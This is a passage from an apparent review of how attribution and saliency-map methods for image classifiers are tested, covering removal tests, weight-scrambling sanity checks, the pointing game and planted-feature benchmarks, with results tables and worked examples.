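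The study is limited because its classifier was right only 57% of the time and the comparison included no black-box methods. Its two results tables also give different attention-masking areas for one method, GMAR (0.412 and 0.445), and the difference is enough to change GMAR's rank. The researchers preferred attention masking as the most principled replacement, and it separated the methods most clearly. But the classifier hadn't been trained on scans with missing patches, so even attention masking may give it somewhat unfamiliar inputs.

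### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures have no class score to plot, so Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, used the probability that the model would write its original response again, averaged over the words, and removed image patches in order of rank. They tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, with questions from six benchmarks. (They label the resulting scores "RISE" after the paper that introduced the tests, but the RISE method wasn't among the eight.)

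Averaged over the six benchmarks, the deletion area was 0.34 for the study's own white-box method, VTRACE, and 0.38 for AttnLRP. It was 0.45 for ReAGent, the only method that works purely by changing the input. Muzellec and colleagues expected the opposite order. But one perturbation method can't represent all of them, and HETA, which uses the model's internals, also averaged 0.45, so access to the model evidently didn't determine which methods did well.

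VTRACE has one step that resembles the test. To put image patches and words on the same scale, it masks all of the image, all of the text, and both, and measures how far the probability of the response falls. This step can't explain VTRACE's lead on image patches, because it doesn't change the order of the patches among themselves. In a joint ranking of patches and words, leaving the step out raised the deletion area only from 0.187 to 0.200, while leaving out the tracing of evidence through the model's intermediate reasoning raised it to 0.273.

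### Methods optimized for the test that judges them

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Their method, AHA, divides the picture into a grid and scores each region. Ordinary sorting would block training, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust it. AHA therefore uses soft sorting, in which two regions with nearly equal scores each count as partly in the top group. It removes or restores regions accordingly, runs the classifier, and adjusts the map-making network to improve both areas.

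They compared it with earlier methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The combined score is again insertion minus deletion, averaged over black, gray and blurred baselines. The last column comes from a different test, which dims each pixel according to its value on the map and records how much of the class score is lost on average. The results are for ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer:

| Method | How it works | Combined score | Seconds per map | Average drop (lower is better) |
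|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradients of inner features | 0.212 | 0.014 | 84.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.369 | 0.251 | 22.9% |
| ViT-CX | Masks patches | 0.396 | 0.860 | 12.5% |
| LeGrad | Gradients of attention | 0.400 | 0.006 | 20.4% |
| MDA | Searches for the best order | 0.456 | 13.645 | 48.7% |
| AHA | Trained on the two tests | 0.473 | 0.016 | 15.9% |
| TIS | Removes sets of patches | 0.496 | 1.167 | 11.2% |
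| AHA, adjusted to each picture | Trained on the two tests | 0.527 | 0.547 | 12.5% |

Among the methods that weren't built around these tests, TIS did best by a wide margin. ViT-CX, which like TIS changes the input, did slightly worse than LeGrad and took over 100 times as long. Grad-CAM came last here, although it tied for first on the breast scans, so a method's success on one transformer is weak evidence that it will work on another.

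AHA's first place is hard to interpret because the deletion area is smallest for whichever removal order makes the classifier fail fastest. On pictures full of holes, that may not be the order of importance. Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks had the same problem. Schinagl and colleagues, aware of the danger, scored regions instead of single pixels so that the network couldn't exploit tiny artefacts, and varied the grid at random during training.

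The average drop suggests that some of AHA's advantage is specific to the tests it trained on. TIS was ahead on that measure, and the adjusted version of AHA only drew level with ViT-CX. MDA is a more extreme case. It searches for the best removal order for each picture and has a high combined score, but its average drop was the second worst, ahead of only Grad-CAM's. This comparison isn't entirely fair to MDA, because the average drop depends on the map's values as well as their order, and a map with a few very high values can do badly even if the order is right.

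Another reason for caution about AHA's fast version is that, once trained, it makes a map without running the classifier on the picture. It predicts which regions would matter from what it learned on other pictures, so it could easily miss a shortcut that the classifier uses only occasionally. The slower version does run the classifier on the picture, during three rounds of adjustment. Schinagl and colleagues also report that AHA did well on ROAD and in a comparison with object outlines, but ROAD is another removal test and the comparison with outlines measures plausibility.

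## Evidence from altering the network or the input

Removal tests change the picture, but researchers can also keep the picture, destroy what the network has learned, and make the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the map can't contain information about what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind and gives an example involving CT scans. Suppose one network is trained on scans with the correct diagnoses and a second on the same scans with the diagnoses shuffled. A method that produced the same maps for both networks couldn't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

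### Scrambling the weights

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random. After each step they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In another version they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 steps, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothes).

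They compared the maps by eye and with three measures. The first was rank correlation, calculated with and without the maps' signs. The second was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The gradient's map and Grad-CAM's map both changed when the network's weights were scrambled, so both methods counted as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any of the networks. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

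Two details complicate these verdicts. First, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a bug in the code had kept the maps of both failing methods identical when the early layers were scrambled. In their own runs, guided backpropagation was still insensitive to the last layer, which is enough for it to fail. Second, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two failing methods. This may only mean that SSIM always rates smooth, coarse maps as similar, but it shows that a pass can depend on the measure.

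### Training on shuffled labels

The second test keeps the network's trained weights but changes the labels it learns from. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network can only have memorized the labels, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

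The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake one for a sensible explanation even though the network had learned nothing about what makes a digit a 0.

### Why Integrated Gradients gave a split result

Integrated Gradients failed the test on visual inspection but passed on one numerical measure. After several steps of randomization, a viewer could still see the bird in its map for a photograph of a junco, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the attribution values were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gradient times input behaved the same way.

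Both methods multiply something that depends on the network by the picture itself. Take a network that just adds up weighted pixels, with a black baseline, and a picture with brightness values (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0):

| | Weights | Integrated Gradients | Without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 1, 1, 3) | (2, 0.8, 0.1, 0) | (2, 0.8, 0.1, 0) |
| Scrambled | (1, −2, −3, 1) | (1, −1.6, −0.3, 0) | (1, 1.6, 0.3, 0) |

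If we ignore signs, both maps have two bright pixels followed by two dark ones, like the picture, and their rank correlation is 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.2 if we keep the signs, and this signed correlation averages zero over many pixels with random weights.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note about* and found a further cause in the MNIST results. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, so with a black baseline they get zero in every map. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two random maps without signs have a correlation above 0.8 even if they share zeros in only half of their pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which they also got by multiplying the same pictures by two unrelated sets of random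 numbers. When they kept the signs instead, the correlation fell to zero.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving out the multiplication. On an Inception network, the resulting maps looked random from the third scrambled layer on, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the full method. On a language model that judges film reviews, the maps from both versions changed as they should. That model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the values in the list leaves little of the input's pattern.

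Integrated Gradients responds to what the network learned, but a map that ignores the signs of its values mainly shows the original photograph. Anyone who uses the method on images should colour positive and negative values differently and, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend, compare the map with one that leaves out the multiplication.

### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird whether the network answered "bird" or "truck", even though that outline looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

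They also showed how an untrained network can produce edges in a gradient map. Their example network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have an active ReLU. In an even patch of sky, all nine are active or all nine are inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. At the border between sky and bird, only some are active, so the values change and the border appears in the map, even if the filter's weights are random.

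Because of this resemblance, a sharp outline of the object isn't evidence that a map is accurate. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that the map is wrong, though, since a trained network may well rely on outlines.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, whichever class the user asks about, in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

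A two-pixel patch shows why. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the network has the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively, so only they send a signal back, and each adds its weights to the map. The sum is (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. For the patch (0, 1), the sum is (0, 2). Guided backpropagation also drops any filter that receives a negative signal from above, but with hundreds of random filters, the remaining ones still average out to the patch. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative signals, so if the second filter receives −1 instead of 1, the result for the first patch is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch.

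Small filters matter here because the average converges with a modest number of them. In one experiment, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than a network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole picture.

Training changes which patches of the image appear in the guided backpropagation map. Early filters, for instance, learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear and the map looks cleaner. But in VGG16 this filtering was nearly the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs, the gradient maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided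 backpropagation map.

### Why Excitation Backprop forgets its starting class

Sixt and colleagues found that the problem extends to most methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule. On VGG16 and ResNet50, the maps from several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Excitation Backprop, deconvolution and RectGrad barely depended on the later layers. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

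Excitation Backprop uses the same positive-only rule, and its random walk down from the chosen class makes the reason easy to see. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B, and at every step the walker stays on the same side with probability 0.6 and crosses over with probability 0.4. The table gives the chances of being at A and at B:

| Steps taken | Start at A | Start at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
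| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three steps, it is almost impossible to tell from the walker's position where the walk began. In general, each layer multiplies the signal by a table of non-negative numbers, and Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions a long product of such tables turns every starting signal into the same pattern, apart from its overall strength. Negative numbers can prevent this. If B sends −0.4 to A instead of 0.4, the signals that start at A and B stay at right angles no matter how many layers they pass through.

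One experiment measured the effect by sending pairs of unrelated random signals down from the top of the network and comparing what arrived, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. All the methods with modified rules reached at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix. Basic LRP also did not show the effect, because it is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks.

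The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop does better because it also uses the negative weights at the top layer, so its maps differ between classes. But every layer below still uses the positive-only rule, and Sixt and colleagues expect the differences to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers near the output. Stopping the walk partway down, as Zhang and colleagues do, should limit this loss because the walk has fewer steps.

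Methods that use the true gradient don't have this problem, and neither do black-box methods. A black-box method builds its map from the network's scores, so if scrambling changes the scores, it changes the data the method uses. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), one of the few studies to have checked, scrambled a network in three different orders and recomputed the maps of a masking method. Eleven of the twelve correlations with the original map were between −0.18 and 0.30. The twelfth, after scrambling a single layer, was 0.92. Because random masks alone can change a map, a fair test of a black-box method should also compare two maps of the intact network.

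### Does the verdict depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the standard datasets made some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one can hardly respond to anything else, so a correct method may produce the same map for both.

They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network was trained to identify the digit and another the added shape. They also placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the one from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed each test. In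 the espresso and baboon example, its map for the trained network marked the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both photographs.

This shows that guided backpropagation can reveal something about training, so calling its maps "independent of the network" is too strong. But it doesn't contradict the explanation of Nie and colleagues, in which training affects the map by changing what the early layers let through. A network whose task doesn't depend on recognizing baboons can learn to filter them out early. These experiments didn't test for the failure that matters most to users, which is that a single network's maps for two classes look the same. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye.

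Whether an attribution method fails can depend on the network as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies one method to several object detectors and reports that the method fails on one of them, FRN.

### Scrambling that leaves the network partly intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) began with two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly when the researchers scrambled the weights of three ImageNet classifiers. But when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs, the same methods were better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients at finding regions that mattered to the class score. Binder and several co-authors had helped to develop LRP, but readers can independently check their objections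 to the weight-scrambling test.

Scrambling a network from the top leaves its lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers of the three-pixel network ignore x3, no change higher up can make x3 matter, and a correct map must still assign it zero. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a scrambled unit, and one group is ten times as active as the other. By a formula from Binder and colleagues, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group contributes at least as much about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting many of the same places after scrambling.

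Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Scrambling one layer near the top of ResNet34 produced class scores that still correlated strongly with the original ones. The network behaved much as before, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

The other objection is to the similarity measures. SSIM includes a term for how closely two maps vary together, which is close to zero if one of them is random noise. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues had measured an average SSIM of 0.0003 between gradient maps and random noise. Gradient maps are noisy, so noise may explain part of their good result.

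Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change the map. They seem right to conclude that the test can show whether scrambling the weights affects a method's maps at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. The photographs probably explain the contradiction they report. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a map that marks this object for every class can do well on a test that blurs the highlighted regions. It would fail only on pictures with two competing objects, where users most need to know which one drove the decision.

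The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing this test the bare minimum for an explanation method, and the noise example shows how little a pass guarantees. A failure is more informative, provided that the tester scrambled the whole network, checked that its scores changed, kept the maps' signs and used a task in which an untrained network would respond to different features than the trained one. Guided backpropagation fails this test, and the proof and the comparisons between classes also count against it.

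### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the bottom layer up. With the noise averaged out, gradient maps looked more similar before and after scrambling, as Binder and colleagues had predicted. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

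Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is

(entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before.

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Entropy should rise because a fully scrambled network has nothing orderly left to explain. A method that returns fresh noise now scores about 0, because its maps are equally disorderly before and after scrambling. But entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If scrambling moved every highlight from the dog to the sky, the score would also be 0, even though the map had changed completely.

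In the revised test, none of the ten methods consistently came first across two ImageNet networks and two smaller ones. Later work hasn't settled on this test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after the reset, so random noise would again score almost perfectly.

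### Small changes to the picture

A map can also change when it seemingly shouldn't. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that someone can alter a picture slightly so that its attribution map changes while the predicted label stays the same. The three-pixel network, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2), has this problem near the point where it saturates. For the image (0.5, 0.49, 1), the score is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). If the second pixel brightens to 0.51, the score rises only to 1, but the gradient drops to (0, 0, 0). The Integrated Gradients map barely changes, from (0.5, 0.49, 0) to about (0.495, 0.505, 0).

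The gradient map is exact in both cases, so instability doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. But an unstable map is a poor summary of what the network does with pictures of this kind, and a doctor who saw the highlights move between two nearly identical scans would have good reason to ignore them.

How much an attack can change a map depends on the data and the method. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked explanations of networks trained on three tables of personal and financial data, and counted how many of the top eight features stayed in the top eight. With ordinary training, 83–88% stayed for the gradient, 90–94% for SmoothGrad and 72–95% for Integrated Gradients.

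### Training networks to have steadier maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the network instead of the attribution method. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), they show that when the picture changes from x to x′, the gradient map changes by at most

max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖,

where H″ measures how sharply the function H bends. Gently bending functions therefore have steady maps, while a kink like the one in the three-pixel network allows a sudden jump.

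They tried to make networks bend less through adversarial training, which trains on pictures altered to cause as much error as possible. In a further version, they blurred the feature maps after an early layer. Both kinds of training made gradient maps steadier when the researchers added random noise to the pictures, and the version with blurring did best. But they also measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's outputs, and on this measure the results were less encouraging. The table gives it for gradient maps, with lower values better (ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet):

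| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Relative change | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Relative change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Blurring undid some of the harm from adversarial training, but ordinary training was still best on all three datasets. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. On ImageNette, the network with the steadier maps made about nine times as many mistakes. Few hospitals would accept that many more mistakes for a better map. However, adversarial training also protects a network against deliberately altered pictures, which may justify some of the loss of accuracy.

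Sixty-five graduate students rated gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They said they trusted the classifications more when the maps came from the blurred networks (3.14 out of 5, against 2.02 for ordinary training), even though those networks were wrong about twice as often. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test black-box methods, so it is unknown whether this training would make maps from LIME or Shapley values more stable.

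A network's owner can also deliberately make both white-box and black-box maps misleading. Studies cited by Sixt and colleagues show this for Grad-CAM, a white-box method, and for LIME and SHAP, which are black-box methods.

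## Evidence from cases where the right answer is known

Some tests of attribution maps, such as removing pixels or scrambling weights, don't require a known correct map. Others compare the map with a known answer, and how much they prove depends on where that answer comes from. An outline drawn by a person shows only where the object is. A feature planted in the training data can show what a network must have learned to use, and weights set by hand show exactly what the network computes.

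### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game along with Excitation Backprop. For a category such as "dog", the software takes the highest point on the map. The point counts as a hit if it lies on any dog that annotators marked in the photograph, and as a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits in each category, averaged over all categories. They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 40,137 from COCO, two public collections with marked objects.

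A method that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC, because the object is so often in the middle. On COCO, where many photographs are crowded, it scores 27.7%. The table adds the results that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for RISE, next to scores they took from an earlier publication on the same networks (all in percent):

| Method | Access | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet50, VOC | ResNet50, COCO |
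|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | None | 69.5 | 27.7 | 69.5 | 27.7 |
| Gradient | White-box | 76.0 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 30.4 |
| Deconvolution | White-box | 75.5 | 38.6 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| Excitation Backprop | White-box | 76.9 | 39.5 | 80.9 | 46.8 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | White-box | 80.0 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 57.4 |
| CAM | Last layer only | – | – | 90.6 | 58.4 |
| RISE | Black-box | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.9 | 55.6 |

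On VGG16, RISE scored highest by a clear margin for VOC but only narrowly for COCO. On ResNet50, CAM and contrastive Excitation Backprop both scored slightly higher than RISE. CAM has no score for VGG16 because it doesn't work on that architecture. The gradient scored below the image-centre baseline on ResNet50 for VOC, so its 76.0% on VGG16 is less impressive than it sounds.

To make the centre less useful, Zhang and colleagues also scored a harder subset of images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. The centre's score on VOC fell to 42.6%. On GoogLeNet, the gradient scored 61.4%, CAM 61.9% and contrastive Excitation Backprop 72.3%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports another black-box success on VGG16: the signed version of the Sobol method led on VOC, and both versions led on COCO.

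Scores for LIME and Kernel SHAP need more care because both methods give every pixel in a segment the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest. The Quantus software counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. If 1,000 pixels tie and 100 of them lie on the object, Quantus counts a full hit, although a pixel drawn at random from the tie would hit the object only 10% of the time. When *Playing the Network Backward* scored the maps by drawing one tied pixel at random, most of the two methods' advantage disappeared.

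The pointing game, like any comparison with a box around the object, measures plausibility unless someone has separately shown that the network uses the object. If a classifier recognized skis from the poles in 30 of 100 photographs, a perfectly faithful map could score at most 70%. The game can still test whether a method distinguishes between categories, because a map that marks the same place for "dog" and "bicycle" will miss one of them if they are in different places.

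### How thresholds change the ranking on skin lesions

Medical studies often compare maps with a specialist's outline instead of a box. To do this, they usually scale the map from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above some threshold, and divide the area shared with the outline by the area the two cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, calculated it for 500 photographs of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 trained to recognize melanoma:

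| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Integrated Gradients with blur | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

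(XRAI is a white-box method that computes Integrated Gradients and then ranks whole regions of the picture by their values.)

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own score never changes. Its maps evidently had only two levels, so moving the threshold didn't affect them. A researcher could therefore make a black-box method look mediocre or excellent by choosing the threshold.

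Aksoy avoids choosing a single threshold by computing the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the curve. XRAI then ranks first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. This is better than using just one threshold, but the result still depends on how the map's values are scaled. For example, squaring the values (1, 0.6, 0.2) gives (1, 0.36, 0.04), which keeps the pixels in the same order but drops the second one at a threshold of 0.5. Two-level maps have an advantage on this measure because the region they select never shrinks as the threshold rises.

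A bigger problem is that nothing in the comparison shows that the classifier relied on the lesions. It was right on 91.75% of the test photographs, but 88.9% of them showed no melanoma, so always answering "no melanoma" would have been nearly as accurate. It detected only 60% of the melanomas. The scores therefore can't be used to distinguish an unfaithful map from a faithful map of a network that used other parts of the image.

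All the methods except blurred Integrated Gradients also did worse on small lesions. Grad-CAM's area fell from 0.171 for large lesions to 0.046 for small ones, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Aksoy cites a 2024 medical imaging study in which the best approach reached only 41% accuracy in highlighting the regions that matter for diagnosis.

### Planting evidence that a network has to use

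If a researcher adds a watermark to every X-ray of a cancer patient, the watermark predicts the label, but the network may still rely on the tumour. This uncertainty about which features the network uses weakened some early benchmarks. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared maps between pairs of networks and pairs of pictures whose features were supposed to differ in importance. It found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features.

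Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that such a network may ignore an object that matches the label if the background is enough to predict it. They make a similar objection to a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, which used photographs of dogs on one kind of background and birds on another. A network trained on these photographs was accurate from the background alone, so the study assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate from the animal alone. A map that marked the animal could therefore have been correct.

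Their own design makes the original evidence useless before adding the new evidence:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin.
2. Alter part of every photograph whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network on the result, and keep it only if it's more than 95% accurate on new photographs.

The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that ignored the watermark would be right about half the time. A network that is right 95% of the time must be using the watermark. In a photograph without a watermark, the evidence is the empty place where it would have been, so the correct region is the same whether or not the watermark is present.

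Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks), and 70 passed the accuracy requirement. For each map they calculated the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the altered region, which should have been close to 100%. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Pixels inside the region therefore got roughly three times as much attribution, on average, as those outside.

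This is a strict test, because faint speckle over the other 60% of the picture adds up. An exact gradient map also has to include small responses to useless pixels, like those in Kim and colleagues' noise patch. But the maps also failed an easier test. As a network learns to use the alteration, the alteration's share of the attribution should rise with the network's accuracy. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this rise consistently.

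The researchers then let the birds keep some of their value by preserving each original label with probability r. Suppose r is 0.7. A network that could see only the birds would be at most 70% accurate, one that could see only the watermark 100%, and one that saw neither 50%. The Shapley value of the watermark for accuracy is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the birds:

(1/2) × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4.

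The birds' Shapley value is (1/2) × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.1, so the watermark should receive at least 80% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. The share that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The share that the gradient assigned stayed in the expected range only for photographs that had the watermark. No method followed the expected pattern for the other alterations, even though SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values.

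Zhou and colleagues used the same design to test attention weights in recurrent language networks. They took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%, hardly more than equal weights would have given them. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that a recurrent network moves information between words before applying attention.

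### Pictures that cannot affect the score

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested attribution methods by making sure that parts of the input could not affect the output being explained. They began with an existing test that places four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. The network had classified each photograph separately with at least 99% confidence. The test computes an attribution map for one photograph's class and scores it by the share of all positive attribution that falls in that photograph, so a uniform map gets 25%.

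Even so, the other photographs can affect the score. If two of them show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, and a map that marks both could be faithful. Rao and colleagues therefore passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classifier, so the other three could not affect its score. They also placed a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that mark anything typical of the class.

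They made 2,000 maps per method for each test, on VGG19 and ResNet152:

| Method | Connected grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| LRP, in one well-chosen version | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse, also marks the disconnected copy |
| Occlusion | Better at deeper layers | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

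Grad-CAM fails because its single weight per feature map also applies to the copy that had no effect. LayerCAM weights each position separately and didn't have this problem.

The gradient's near-perfect result is less informative, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero and the method therefore can't fail. The test also doesn't measure whether the method marks the right things inside the correct photograph. On the connected grid, positive values were almost as common in the wrong photographs as in the right one.

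Much of this is noise that averaging cancels. For example, four pixels in the correct photograph might have the values (3, −1, 2, −2) and four in another (2, −3, 1, −1). The positive values add up to 5 and 3, so the correct photograph gets 62.5% of the positive total. Averaging each group first gives 0.5 and −0.25, so the correct photograph gets 100%. Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients maps over a wide area made them more accurate on VGG19 than Grad-CAM's. Blurring gradient times input also helped on VGG19, but not on ResNet152 or on a VGG19 with batch normalization, a layer that recentres the activations. They suspect that recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so blurring has no pattern to recover.

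The comparison also depends on how much of the network each method explains. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the same last layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM on the connected grid.

### Artificial birds and scenes

A planted watermark is unlike the evidence that classifiers normally use. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead uses pictures of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Researchers can erase the beak and redraw the picture without leaving a hole. The training pictures also included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is still within the training distribution.

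To measure how much each part of the bird matters, Hesse and colleagues remove it and record the drop in the network's score. They then add up the attribution within each part and check whether these totals agree with the drops. Like occlusion, this can miss redundant parts, so a separate test lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the species. If the beak and tail together are enough, and so are the wings alone, a map that highlights either set gets the full score. They applied the tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. However, the network's training included only the changes made by the test itself, so a black-box method that covers pixels with gray squares still gives the network images unlike any it was trained on.

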